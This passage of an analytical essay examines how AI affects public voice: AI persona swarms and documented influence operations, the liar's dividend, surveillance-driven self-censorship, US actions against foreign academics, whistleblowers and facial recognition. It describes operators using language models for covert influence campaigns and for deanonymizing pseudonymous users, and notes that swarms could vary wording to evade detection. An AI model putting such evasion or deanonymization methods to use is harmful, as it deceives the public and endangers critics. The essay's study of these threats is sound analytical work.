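5. They harass critics. Thousands of personas can abuse a journalist or whistleblower and adjust to each response. By the time a monitoring team has worked out that the anger is artificial, the target may have left public life.

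Older networks of fake accounts mostly copied and pasted, and platforms caught them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike. An AI swarm would vary its wording and timing, making it harder to detect. Real people also post in sudden bursts when something angers them, so a platform that cracks down on anything that looks coordinated could silence an actual protest.

Schroeder and colleagues doubt that well-meaning groups could respond by running swarms of their own, because outrage spreads better than civil argument and honest groups would not impersonate people. They are more hopeful about some other responses. People may move to smaller groups or rely more on professional journalism, and platforms would lose money if users left in disgust.

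### Counting voices that are not independent

A crowd can be wiser than its members because their individual errors partly cancel out, but this works only if the errors are reasonably independent. Suppose *n* people each estimate the same thing, and everyone's error has the same variance, σ² (a measure of how widely the errors spread). Let ρ be the correlation between any two people's errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the crowd's average is then

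σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of *m* fully independent estimates has a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of voices, meaning the number of independent people who would be as informative as the whole crowd:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With 1,000 voices and a correlation of 0.1, the result is 1,000 ÷ 100.9, or about 10.

| Voices heard | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 |
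|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.1 even a million people count as no more than ten independent ones. Neighbours who read the same newspaper can easily be this correlated, and crowds had this weakness long before AI. A swarm makes this weakness worse in two ways. Its accounts all express one operator's view, so their correlation is close to 1 and they count as a single voice. Real people who adopt that view from them also become more correlated with each other.

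Readers cannot see the correlation ρ, so they have to guess it from how similar the messages look, and AI rewording makes that guess unreliable. Someone who assumes a correlation of 0.01 will think she has heard the equivalent of 91 people when she has heard one.

The formula deals only with random error, but a swarm also biases the result in a direction its operator chooses. Suppose 100 residents comment independently on a hospital and 70 are critical. An operator then adds comments from 150 invented residents who praise it, and the critical share falls from 70 percent to 28 percent. A reader who knew that one operator wrote all 150 could count them as a single comment and would still find 69 percent critical.

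### Campaigns that investigators have caught

Much of the public evidence about AI influence campaigns comes from companies that catch their own customers running them. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers four covert influence operations, most of which used ChatGPT to write posts or articles. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two Chinese campaigns, and its *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a Russian one. OpenAI rates most of these operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for activity that stays on one platform and does not spread, to 6.

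| Campaign | Likely origin | What it did | Measured reach | Breakout Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Fish Food" | Russia | Batches of comments for accounts on X and Telegram | 57 to over 150,000 views for posts from one batch | High 3 |
| "Trolling Stone" | Several countries, including Pakistan | Articles and comments defending an alleged Russian cult leader arrested in Argentina | Usually under ten reactions per Facebook post, but some articles ran on Argentine news sites | Low 4 |
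| "No Bell" | Russia | Articles on African politics, many under the name of an apparently invented academic | About 3,000 followers for its largest known Facebook page, but articles ran on several African news sites | Low 4 |
| Attack on Japan's Sanae Takaichi | China | Hashtags, memes and videos | At most 4 views per YouTube video and 108 per meme on the art site Pixiv | Not rated |
| "Tech and Tariffs" | China | Comments and cartoons about US technology policy | Little or no engagement | 1 |
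| International Burke Institute | Russia | Posts promoting a fake think tank | Few views per post, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for most of its Telegram channels | Low 3 |

In the Fish Food campaign, an operator generated seven posts with one prompt, and six of them appeared on different X accounts. The most popular had more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views on an account with 827 followers. This is only one batch, but it suggests that an account's existing audience mattered far more than the AI's writing.

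Trolling Stone and No Bell did badly on social media but better with editors. OpenAI could not find out how the Argentine articles were accepted. An article on a news site may persuade more readers than a comment would, because it benefits from the site's reputation.

The campaign against Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister, was a small part of a larger effort. A ChatGPT user with links to Chinese law enforcement asked the model to help plan the campaign, and it refused. The user later asked it to polish status reports, which showed that the campaign had gone ahead with other tools. The reports described at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and Chinese AI models run on local computers. One proposal was to send Japanese politicians complaints from email accounts posing as foreign residents.

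View counts would miss much of this effort's purpose, because harassing a dissident can succeed by wearing that person down, even if no one else sees it. The same user described provoking a Chinese dissident, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of reports that his replies broke the rules. Operators also claimed to have created dozens of lookalike accounts. By late November 2025, X had restricted Hui's account, and people who searched for him found the imitations. OpenAI could not confirm that the reports caused the restriction. The user also said that in 2023 operators had spread a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for another dissident, Jie Lijian, who was alive.

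None of these operations was a swarm in the full sense, because people still typed prompts and managed accounts. Some operators are moving towards full swarms, however. The other Chinese campaign that OpenAI exposed in June blamed data centres for high electricity bills. Its work reports set out plans for "persistent and credible" accounts that would appear to have everyday lives, backup accounts, and repeated testing of topics and audiences.

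OpenAI's reports probably understate the problem. The company sees only what happens on its own systems, so it can't observe operators who run freely available models themselves. The best campaigns are also the hardest to notice. OpenAI also has a stake in these cases, since one network falsely accused it of leaking users' data and the campaign about electricity attacked an industry it depends on.

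### Does anyone pay attention?

Sceptics have a good case that online influence campaigns are limited by people's attention rather than by the supply of content. Even before language models arrived, there was far more online than anyone could read, and more posts do not give people more time to read them. Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite research on the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, in which 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They reply that human labour limited that operation, and that it also aimed to spread distrust. The first point is plausible, but the campaigns of 2025 and 2026 used AI to write their material, and most still found few readers.

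Attention is easier to win when people badly want news and cannot get it. In January 2026, while the Iranian government was restricting the internet during mass protests, the monitoring group NewsGuard found seven AI-generated videos of the protests with about 3.5 million views in total, an average of half a million each. *AI-created Iran protest videos gain traction* (Chopra, 2026) reports that both supporters and opponents of the government had made some of them. The view counts do not show that anyone was fooled.

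The sceptics' evidence mostly concerns national or international audiences, where a new account has to compete with celebrities and news organisations. But a forum for patients in one town may get only a few posts a day, and a handful of accounts could dominate it without any followers. Published reach figures don't show how often this happens, because investigators look mainly at large campaigns and foreign governments.

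### The liar's dividend

Fake material can also help guilty people who never use it, because they can dismiss true evidence as fake. Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron introduced the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit in 2018. They argued that genuine recordings would become easier to deny as realistic forgeries became common.

An example with invented numbers shows why this could work even on careful people. Suppose 10 percent of officials abuse their power, and a damaging video surfaces in 20 percent of those cases. When forgery is difficult, a fake video surfaces for only 0.1 percent of honest officials. The likelihood ratio is 200, and a viewer who sees a video should be about 96 percent sure of abuse. If easier forgery raises the figure for honest officials to 2 percent, the ratio falls to 10 and the viewer should be only about 53 percent sure. Genuine videos are then much weaker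 evidence, even though the videos themselves are the same. An expert who can reliably tell real videos from fake ones would restore their value as evidence.

In this example the guilty official benefits before he says anything. His denial should add little, because an honest official would also deny the video. The denial helps him further only if it reminds people that the video could be fake, when they had overlooked that possibility, or gives his supporters an excuse they were looking for.

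In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested both kinds of appeal in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Of these, 11,820 read about a real scandal involving one of four politicians who were no longer active, and 3,467 watched a video of one. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed that it is hard to know what to believe these days, and another accused the politician's opponents of a smear. The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each claim raised support for the politician compared with no response.

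| The politician's claim | Text scandals, all studies | Video, February 2021 | Video, November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tell what is true | 0.17 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Opponents are behind it | 0.21 | No clear effect | 0.14 |

In the first study, 44 percent of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they would not support the politician. Among those who also read a claim that the story was misinformation, the figure was 32 to 34 percent. The claims worked on independents and, somewhat less well, on supporters of the other party. In a further experiment, fact-checking could eliminate the gain in support.

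These results are less about AI than they may seem. Schiff and colleagues found that calling a story fake worked better than apologising or staying silent, and at least as well as an ordinary denial. They did not show that it worked better than a denial, which politicians have always been able to issue. People did not consistently stop believing the story, and some seem to have forgiven the politician while still thinking the scandal was real. General trust in the media did not fall.

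The video results are reassuring but old. The share of participants who had never heard of software that could fake video fell from 22 percent in 2021 to 8 percent in November 2022. Growing awareness could explain why one claim worked against video in the second study but not in the first, though partisan feeling may also have been stronger then because the 2022 elections had just taken place.

A newer test had a different result. In *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) showed 182 people, mostly German students, a genuine clip of one of two American state politicians slurring a speech. Participants then read either an apology or a false claim that the video was a deepfake. Those who read the false claim rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale. Their belief that the video was manipulated was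 also about 0.9 points stronger.

The size of this effect is hard to interpret because there was no group in which the politician stayed silent. An apology for being drunk at work confirms that it happened, so the gap may reflect harm from the apology as well as benefit from the lie. The belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the gap in leadership ratings. The participants also had no prior opinion of these politicians, and Grohmann and colleagues collected the data in early 2024, before the best current video generators existed. Together, the two sets of experiments suggest that video offers some protection against a false denial, but how much it offers now is unknown.

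### Genuine recordings that people called fake

In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol publicly claimed that AI had generated a leaked recording of him and two others making embarrassing remarks about the country's 2018 revolution and its political leaders. Investigations showed that the recording was authentic. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) coded 105 of the most-liked comments under Ardol's statement on X. Of these, 91.4 percent expressed distrust of him, and only 1.9 percent accepted his claim.

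Many commenters pointed to the inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices, which they thought AI couldn't produce. That argument was reasonable in 2023 but is weaker now. Others cited Ardol's reputation. Mohamed found a similar pattern in responses to a recording of Sudan's army chief that really was fake. There, 82.1 percent of comments were distrustful, but only about a tenth of the reasons people gave concerned AI. People mostly attacked whoever had posted the recording. Commenters on X are not a representative sample of the Sudanese public, but their reactions suggest that an official with a bad reputation may gain little from calling a real recording fake, while a trusted one could gain a good deal.

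After Iranian security forces killed protesters in January 2026, an AI-generated image of hundreds of bodies in a Tehran morgue spread widely. Government supporters used it to cast doubt on a real photograph from the same morgue, according to France 24's *How AI-generated images are being used to deny the massacre of protesters* (2026). France 24 confirmed the scene in the photograph by comparing it with several authentic videos, some filmed in the same courtyard. *Iran crackdown* (2026), from the European Broadcasting Union's verification service, EBU Spotlight, independently examined footage from the morgue. At least 40 bodies are visible in three clips, and a screen for families indicated that hundreds had arrived since 8 January.

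A government's opponents can also dismiss real evidence as fake. On 28 February 2026, American strikes hit a school in the Iranian city of Minab, and Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths. When the foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small graves, some opposition accounts abroad said it was AI-generated. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that later checks confirmed the photograph was real. Iran's government had spent decades dismissing evidence of its own violence as foreign fabrication, so some people no longer believed it even when it told the truth.

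These accusations sound plausible partly because fakes do reach careful people. DW reports that in March 2026 the largest Dutch news agency removed about 1,000 photographs related to Iran from its database because it suspected that AI had altered some of them.

Officials can also claim that images are AI-generated without saying which ones. After riots in France in October 2026, President Emmanuel Macron accused foreign leaders of amplifying AI-generated images of the unrest. *Macron's AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that he did not say which images he meant. Fakes may well have been circulating, and nothing shows that he was dismissing genuine footage. But a general warning casts some doubt on every video of the riots and gives journalists no specific image to check, whereas they could test Ardol's claim by examining one recording.

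Denying real evidence also works without AI, and a false majority can make it more effective. In November 2025, CNN published verified videos that supported witnesses' accounts of a deadly police crackdown after Tanzania's election. Over about two weeks, the fact-checking project Piga Firimbi counted up to 30 hashtags and keywords in posts that blamed protesters for the violence and called reports of the killings fake or foreign-funded. AI may or may not have written some of these posts.

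Investigators eventually confirmed the recordings from Khartoum, Tehran and Minab. Alimardani and Rigot argue that this often comes too late, because a lie needs only "an interval of doubt" in which the public makes up its mind. If they are right, false claims of fakery should do more harm to protests and elections, which depend on quick reactions, than to courts that can wait for an expert. Secure records of where a picture came from could shorten the delay, but only if someone takes the picture. During the January crackdown in Iran, guards at checkpoints searched phones and detained people who had protest footage. One woman in Tehran watched cleaning crews wash blood from the streets of her neighbourhood and did not dare to photograph it.

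## Surveillance and the decision to speak up

The woman in Tehran knew what she had seen, and only fear kept her from recording it. A nurse in a democratic country who finds a falsified waiting list faces far less danger, but she makes the same kind of decision. Her superiors can influence it without punishing her if she thinks they would find out who spoke and might retaliate.

### The price of speaking

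Suppose that speaking up is worth *b* to the nurse, counting both the chance of a remedy and the satisfaction of having done the right thing. Let *i* be the chance that the people she accuses identify her, *q* the chance that they punish a speaker they have identified, and *L* what the punishment would cost her. The expected value of speaking is

b − i × q × L

She speaks if this is above zero, which means as long as *i* is less than *b* / (*q* × *L*).

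Suppose a citizen values speaking up at 10 and avoiding punishment at 1,000, and an identified speaker has a 5 percent chance of being punished. Being identified then carries an expected loss of 50. If her chance of being identified is 10 percent, her expected loss from speaking is 5, so she speaks. Once that chance exceeds 20 percent, the expected loss is more than 10 and she stays silent.

Other people have different breaking points. All the numbers in this table are invented.

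| Who is speaking | Value of speaking | Chance of punishment once identified | Cost of punishment | Falls silent when the chance of identification exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse | 10 | 5% | 1,000 | 20% |
| A citizen who risks only a rebuke | 10 | 5% | 100 | Never |
| A foreign student who risks deportation | 10 | 5% | 5,000 | 4% |
| An insider with proof of fraud | 50 | 50% | 1,000 | 10% |

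A government could watch all four equally closely and silence only some of them. The citizen would speak even if she were certain to be recognised, because she would expect to lose only 5. The student would stop speaking once the chance of being recognised reached 4 percent. People with the most to lose stop speaking first, and they are often the ones officials can most easily mistreat.

People act on what they believe about the chance of being identified rather than doing this arithmetic, so a rumour of surveillance can silence them as effectively as actual surveillance. One frightening arrest may influence them more than its probability justifies. But repression can also make people angry, which raises the value they place on speaking.

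### What AI makes cheaper

Most ordinary speech used to be safe because nobody had time to read it. An analyst who spends ten seconds on each social media post needs about 2,800 hours to read a million of them, which costs about $111,000 at $40 an hour. Language models process text in fragments called tokens. At ten cents per million tokens and 100 tokens per post, a small model could read the same million posts for about $10. These figures are illustrative, but they show why the cost of reading no longer protects most ordinary speech.

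Mistakes make automated reading of posts less useful for catching real offenders. If 100 of a million posts threaten violence and the software catches 90 of them, a false-alarm rate of only 1 percent adds about 10,000 harmless posts to the list. Police trying to prevent attacks would struggle to use that list, but the errors would matter little to an official who wants critics to feel watched. People who see others get into trouble for harmless posts may avoid the whole subject.

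Software also makes it easier to combine records from different offices. The political scientist David Karpa describes several American examples in a 2026 essay, *We Asked Americans About Government Surveillance in 2022. Now It's Happening*. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) decides where to conduct raids using an app from the data company Palantir, which draws on the Medicaid health insurance records of 79 million people, including their addresses. ICE has also bought tools that monitor social media and track phones. The location data comes from advertising inside phone apps, so the agency can buy it without the warrant it would need to get such data from a phone company. A user can draw a circle around a protest on a map and see where the phones inside it went afterwards. *Understanding ICE Surveillance* (2026), a brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School, concludes that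 ICE has built a national surveillance infrastructure that reaches even cities that call themselves sanctuaries.

Sharing information between offices can silence people even when no one collects anything new. Undocumented immigrants are less likely to report crimes to local police who help ICE enforce immigration law. In the model's terms, a report to one office gives another a way to identify the person who made it.

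Pseudonyms offer less protection than they used to. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) found that language models could infer details such as a Reddit user's location, income and sex from ordinary comments. The best model's first guess was right about 85 percent of the time, at roughly a hundredth of the cost of human investigators. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Paleka and colleagues, 2026) matched pseudonymous accounts to real people. Its best method identified 68 percent of users, with about nine in ten matches correct, while older techniques identified almost none. The study needed accounts whose owners could be confirmed, and those people may be less careful than someone hiding from an employer. Governments can often use a simpler method and order the platform to name the account's owner.

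### Experiments on the chilling effect

In June 2013 the former intelligence contractor Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency was collecting. The revelations changed how likely people thought it was that someone was watching them, but not the penalty for reading about a sensitive subject. In *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, Festic, Büchi and colleagues review the studies that followed. One found a significant drop in views of 48 privacy-sensitive Wikipedia articles. Another found fewer Google searches for sensitive terms across 41 countries, and a third found more use of the private search engine DuckDuckGo. These studies measured real behaviour on a large scale, but they compared periods before and after a single event, so something else that summer might explain part of the change. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing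 which participants are prompted to think about surveillance.

The largest recent experiment took place in Kazakhstan, an authoritarian state whose government once made people install software that let it decrypt their internet traffic. *Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) surveyed 5,025 people online in November 2023. One randomly chosen group first read that the government might be able to see what people do online. A second group read that encryption kept their answers confidential, and a third read only standard instructions. All three groups then received three politically sensitive questions and a harmless one about working more than 50 hours a week, each with the option "prefer not to answer".

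| Is this justified? | Refused to answer, standard instructions | Change after the surveillance reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Joining protests for political change | 28.6% | +4.0 points |
| Helping Russia avoid Western sanctions | 31.7% | +2.5 points |
| Russia's invasion of Ukraine | 31.6% | +3.2 points |

The reminder raised refusals by 3.3 percentage points on average and had no effect on the harmless question. Only the result for protests is clearly larger than chance would produce. The assurance of privacy made no measurable difference. Karpa suggests that people feel a loss of privacy more strongly than a gain, but participants may not have believed the assurance, since the researchers paid them through their phone numbers and people in Kazakhstan must register SIM cards with an identity document.

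The reminder raised the refusal rate by 6.1 points among people who followed foreign media, compared with 0.9 points among everyone else. One explanation is that better-informed people know which questions are dangerous. But people who followed only domestic media were already much more likely to refuse, so there may have been few left for the reminder to deter.

Refusals to answer can distort a survey's results as well as shrink its sample. Karpa's figures imply that, among people who gave an opinion on the invasion, about 37 percent called it justified without the reminder and 40 percent with it. The reminder mainly removed answers critical of Russia. A difference this small could be chance, but it is in the direction one would expect if critics were more frightened than supporters.

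Festic and colleagues looked for the same effect in a democracy with strong data protection. Over six weeks in 2023, 827 internet users in German-speaking Switzerland received 19 prompts on their phones or computers, each with a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject. A randomly selected seven in ten of the articles concerned surveillance. For example, some participants read about new abortion bans in American states, while others read about women who deleted period-tracking apps because they feared someone would use the data against them. Participants then said how comfortable they would feel giving an opinion on the subject online, searching for information about it, or disclosing something personal.

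After the surveillance version, the same person's comfort with giving an opinion was 0.17 points lower on a five-point scale, about half the 0.36-point gap between women and men. The odds of feeling comfortable searching fell by 13 percent, and the odds of being willing to disclose something personal fell by 23 percent. The effects did not clearly accumulate. People who happened to receive more surveillance articles were less comfortable searching, but no less comfortable giving opinions or disclosing information. Comfort with giving opinions rose slightly over the six weeks.

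The articles may also have affected participants in some way other than making them feel watched. They raised participants' sense of being watched by only 0.04 points, much less than they lowered comfort with giving opinions. For example, a story about women deleting apps could make abortion itself seem a riskier subject. Most of the answers are also about how people said they felt, which may differ from what they would do.

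Other studies have found no chilling effect. Festic and colleagues cite a panel survey of 504 people in Hong Kong, conducted before and after the national security law, that found no direct effect on political expression. Opponents of the government were more afraid of the law, but this fear was associated with more careful use of privacy settings and more political activity.

### Students, protesters and critics in the United States

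The most detailed evidence of a democracy combining monitoring with punishment comes from the American government's treatment of foreign students and academics since 2025. In January of that year, President Trump signed two executive orders, one on foreign terrorism and one on antisemitism. An accompanying fact sheet warned foreigners who had joined what it called pro-jihadist protests that "we will find you, and we will deport you."

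Several associations of academics, led by the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), sued. The AAUP's *Plaintiffs-Appellees’/Cross-Appellants’ Principal and Response Brief* (2026) cites trial evidence to describe how officials found the protesters. In March 2025 the investigative arm of ICE began looking for noncitizens who had taken part in pro-Palestinian campus protests. Its largest source, with more than 5,000 names, was Canary Mission, a website that profiles people it considers hostile to Israel, Jews or the United States. Analysts researched the people named and wrote reports on about 200 of them. The reports included unchecked accusations from outsiders. Officials then referred people to the State Department, which could revoke a visa or declare a permanent resident deportable. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Student Deportation Policy Ruled Unconstitutional* notes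 that a second private group, Betar U.S., provided tips.

One of the reports concerned Rümeysa Öztürk, a Turkish doctoral student at Tufts University who had co-written an article criticising the university's response to student resolutions about Israel. The State Department memo that recommended revoking her visa acknowledged that the Department of Homeland Security had supplied no evidence that she had engaged in antisemitic activity or publicly supported terrorism. A senior official approved the revocation anyway. Plain-clothes agents then arrested her on the street, and a video of the arrest spread widely.

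AI's role in these cases is less clear than that of websites and analysts. Axios reported in March 2025 that the State Department planned AI-assisted reviews of the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders, under a programme called "Catch and Revoke". Later that month the department ordered consular officers to screen the social media of visa applicants and some existing visa holders. But in the trial evidence about the five best-documented cases, people compiled reports from lists and online articles. They got through at most about one in 25 of the names from Canary Mission, while AI could plausibly have covered all of them.

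In *Findings of Fact and Rulings of Law* (Young, 2025), the federal judge who heard the case found "by clear and convincing evidence" that the secretaries of state and homeland security had intentionally chilled the speech of the associations' noncitizen members. He found that officials meant to make an example of a few people so that others would stop protesting. *AAUP v. Rubio and Big Chill* (2025), a legal commentary on the ruling, explains that this tactic is efficient because frightened people censor themselves, while direct censorship is laborious and works case by case.

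Three professors described what they had given up:

- Nadje Al-Ali of Brown University cancelled trips abroad, stopped attending protests and signing open letters, and abandoned an article about Hamas and Israel.
- Megan Hyska of Northwestern University withheld a finished opinion piece critical of the Trump administration.
- Bernhard Nickel of Harvard University stopped protesting, signing letters and writing for the public, and cancelled a visit to his terminally ill brother.

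All three are permanent residents, and the government had not tried to deport any of them. Hyska's case shows how fear can spread to other kinds of criticism, since the arrests concerned protests about one war and her article criticised the administration in general.

One side chose these witnesses, and their testimony cannot show how many academics fell silent. Yet the most frightened people were unlikely to appear in court, because Young refused to let witnesses testify anonymously. Some less personal evidence supports the testimony. Previously active noncitizen members of the AAUP stopped attending its online meetings or kept their cameras off, and the Middle East Studies Association, another plaintiff, expected its membership to end the year about 10 percent below forecast.

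The government denies that it had such a policy. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that nobody has a right to a visa and that the government may remove visitors who support Hamas or disrupt universities. On appeal, government lawyers called the members' fears subjective and unreasonable and pointed out that officials had not acted against the members. The AAUP replied that a credible threat is enough to silence people and noted that the government had not contested the judge's findings of fact.

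In January 2026 Young declared the policy unconstitutional and set it aside. He also ordered that the associations' members be protected from retaliation through their immigration status, but the appeals court suspended that part in April. The Knight First Amendment Institute, whose lawyers represent the associations, said in August that the chilling effect continues because the government still claims the power to do the same thing under existing immigration law. The government filed its latest arguments, the *Government's Response and Reply* (2026), on 29 October. According to the institute's case page, *American Association of University Professors v. Rubio*, both sides have finished their written arguments and are waiting for a hearing date.

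A second federal judge, Noël Wise, reached a similar conclusion in August (*Judge rules Trump policies deporting foreign students based on speech unconstitutional*, Spitalniak, 2026). The student newspaper the Stanford Daily brought that case, and Law360's *9th Circ. Fast-Tracks Trump Admin's Student Speech Appeal* reports that another appeals court has agreed to hear the government's appeal quickly. Either ruling could still be overturned on appeal.

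The AAUP also says the administration has used the same legal arguments against noncitizens who criticise social media companies it favours or foreign politicians it supports. Citizens can't be deported for criticising anyone, so the experience of foreign academics is a poor guide to how most Americans would react to the same monitoring.

Many Americans may not object to such surveillance. In late 2022 Karpa and Michael Rochlitz asked 1,000 of them about an imaginary government system that would combine facial recognition, video and official databases. Of those who read that the system could identify people at unauthorised political protests, about 41 percent approved. Approval was 33 percent among people under 30 and 51 percent among those over 60. Karpa suggests that young people were more likely to imagine themselves as targets. The survey measured approval, not whether anyone would stay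 at home or keep quiet. Still, its results suggest that people who expect no harm from surveillance may do little to defend those who expect to be harmed.

### Whistleblowers and reporters' sources

Insiders reveal things that no patient or protester could know. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners' 2024 *Report to the Nations* analysed 1,921 cases of fraud within organisations. Tips exposed 43 percent of them, more than three times as many as any other method, and employees provided about half the tips. The report covers only frauds that somebody discovered and investigated, but it shows how much detection depends on the culprit's colleagues.

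Insiders are also in the worst position in the speaking model. Few people have access to the evidence, so an insider who speaks up is easy to identify, and the employer they accuse can punish them. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied frauds at large American companies. In 82 percent of cases with a named employee whistleblower, the whistleblower reported being fired, pushed out or given significantly different duties.

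The number of witnesses determines how much damage fear does. Suppose that a hospital mistreats 100 patients and each has a 5 percent chance of complaining, independently of the others. The chance of at least one complaint is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 percent. Now suppose that only two accountants know about a fraud and each has a 37 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does so is about 60 percent. Halving everyone's willingness to speak has very different effects:

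| Who knows | Chance of at least one report | After fear halves each person's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 patients | 99% | 92% |
| 2 accountants | 60% | 34% |

Fear alone is therefore much less likely to hide abuse that many people see than abuse that few people see, although one complaint may not be enough to prompt an investigation. The real effect on the accountants could be worse, because they work in the same office and the same threat may silence both.

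In April 2025 Reuters reported that Trump appointees had told managers at the US Environmental Protection Agency that DOGE, Elon Musk's cost-cutting team, was using AI to monitor workers. Its anonymous sources said the software looked for language hostile to Trump or Musk in staff communications. The agency replied that it was looking at AI to make its work more efficient, and that it was not using AI to make personnel decisions in concert with DOGE. It did not directly say whether software was reading employees' messages. Even if the report was wrong, workers who believed it had reason to be careful, including when discussing with colleagues whether something they had seen was illegal.

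AI adds less to a leak investigation when the employer already keeps good records. In 2017 the FBI took only days to identify Reality Winner, a contractor later sentenced to more than five years in prison for sending a news site a classified report on Russian hacking. Logs showed that six people had printed the report and that only Winner had emailed the news site from a work computer. Investigators could examine six people without a language model. AI would help more with leaks that thousands of employees could have made, or with sources who passed on information in conversation and left no access log.

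Someone can also find a source by watching the reporter. In January 2025 WhatsApp notified roughly 90 people, including journalists, that they had been targeted with spyware from Paragon, a company that sells to governments. The Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, later found traces of the spyware on the phones of two European journalists. This kind of attack is especially damaging because a reporter's phone may contain messages from dozens of sources, most of them unconnected to the story that attracted attention. Spyware does not depend on AI, but a phone can hold years of messages and recordings, and AI makes it practical to search all of them for anyone who has talked to the reporter.

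Sources can reduce the risk by meeting in person or using encrypted drop boxes. These precautions take time and skill, and a clerk who has never spoken to a reporter may not know about them until after sending a careless first email.

### How much silence does surveillance cause?

The experimental effects are small. In Kazakhstan, willingness to answer fell by 3.3 percentage points. If the chance that abuse sets off an alarm fell by the same amount, the likelihood ratio in the earlier example would fall only from 12 to about 11.3.

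But the experiment measured the effect of a written reminder, not of surveillance itself. People in Kazakhstan already knew that their government watched them, and about three in ten refused to answer the sensitive questions even without a reminder. Some of them may have had no opinion, so the total effect of fear lies somewhere between a few percentage points and thirty. The participants in Switzerland had little to fear. Neither experiment included an actual threat, which no ethics board would allow.

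Survey respondents are also easier to silence than whistleblowers, because they gain almost nothing by answering and a slight worry is enough to put them off. Someone whose mother died on a hospital waiting list has a strong reason to speak and may do so despite considerable risk. Small effects in surveys could therefore understate or overstate the effect on real complaints, and nobody has measured that effect in a controlled way.

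The effects of AI are also hard to separate from those of punishment, because the two multiply in the speaking model. The nurse, for example, again has 10 to gain from speaking and 1,000 to lose from punishment. At first she has a 10 percent chance of being identified and, if identified, a 2 percent chance of being punished.

| What changes | Chance of identification | Chance of punishment once identified | Expected loss | Does she speak? |
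|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 2% | 2 | Yes |
| Better surveillance | 30% | 2% | 6 | Yes |
| Harsher treatment | 10% | 5% | 5 | Yes |
| Both | 30% | 5% | 15 | No |

Neither change silences her by itself, so her silence can't be attributed to just one of them. What would have happened without one of them depends on the kind of speech.

The professors in the AAUP case had mostly given up signing letters, publishing articles and attending protests. A person who signs a letter has already given her name, so AI can't make her any easier to identify. The professors' testimony refers mainly to the arrests, especially the video of Öztürk's. For them, the threat of punishment had changed far more than the chance of being recognised. AI matters most for speech that used to be safe because it was obscure, such as a pseudonymous post or a remark in a work chat. The fall in Wikipedia reading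 after Snowden's revelations suggests that people give up some activity of this kind even when nobody is being arrested for it. A survey that randomly varied both the risk of identification and the severity of the penalty could test how the two interact.

Surveillance may also outlast the government that introduced it. Karpa calls this a ratchet effect, because collecting and connecting records is hard to undo once agencies have done it. A court can strike down a punishment, as Young did, but a new government can bring it back. Someone who criticises officials today has to consider how a later government might treat critics, as well as how the present one does, because the later government could inherit the posts, the location records and the software to search them.

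## Facial recognition and protest

Patients who complain to a hospital depend on it to count their complaints honestly and pass them on. If 500 of them protest outside the health ministry, they don't need anyone to pass their complaints on. Each has given up an afternoon and taken some risk, so the size of the crowd shows roughly how many people feel strongly enough to do that. A local official who could lose a letter also can't easily hide a crowd from superiors in the capital, reporters, or other patients who thought they were alone.

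A crowd also used to give its members some anonymity. Police could photograph 500 faces, but putting names to them took a lot of work. Facial recognition software turns a photograph of a face into a set of numbers and looks for a close match in a database of known faces. Police can run it live, as people march past, or later on recorded video. According to the campaign group Privacy International (2025), police can also use it on protesters it can't name at once. They can track an unknown protester from camera to camera until she reaches her car or front door, or group many photographs of her so that an officer is more likely to recognise her.

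### Why organisers matter more than marchers

Fear of being identified can keep people from protesting, just as it can stop a nurse from reporting a falsified waiting list. Protest is also vulnerable because most people will join only if enough others do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978 that the size of a protest can depend on one person. Suppose 100 residents are angry. The first will protest alone, the second will join if one other person is protesting, the third if two are, and so on up to the last, who will join only if the other 99 have. In this case, all 100 end up protesting.

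Suppose the police visit the second resident the night before and persuade her to stay home. The third needs two companions, sees only one, and leaves. Everyone after him leaves too, so the protest consists of one person. If the police had visited the last resident instead, 99 people would still have come.

Real crowds are less fragile than this, but the example shows why a government would want to know who starts protests. Facial recognition can help identify them, because the same people tend to show up early and often. Police who have video of several small gatherings can pick out the regulars and visit them before the next gathering.

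### What Chinese police bought after unrest

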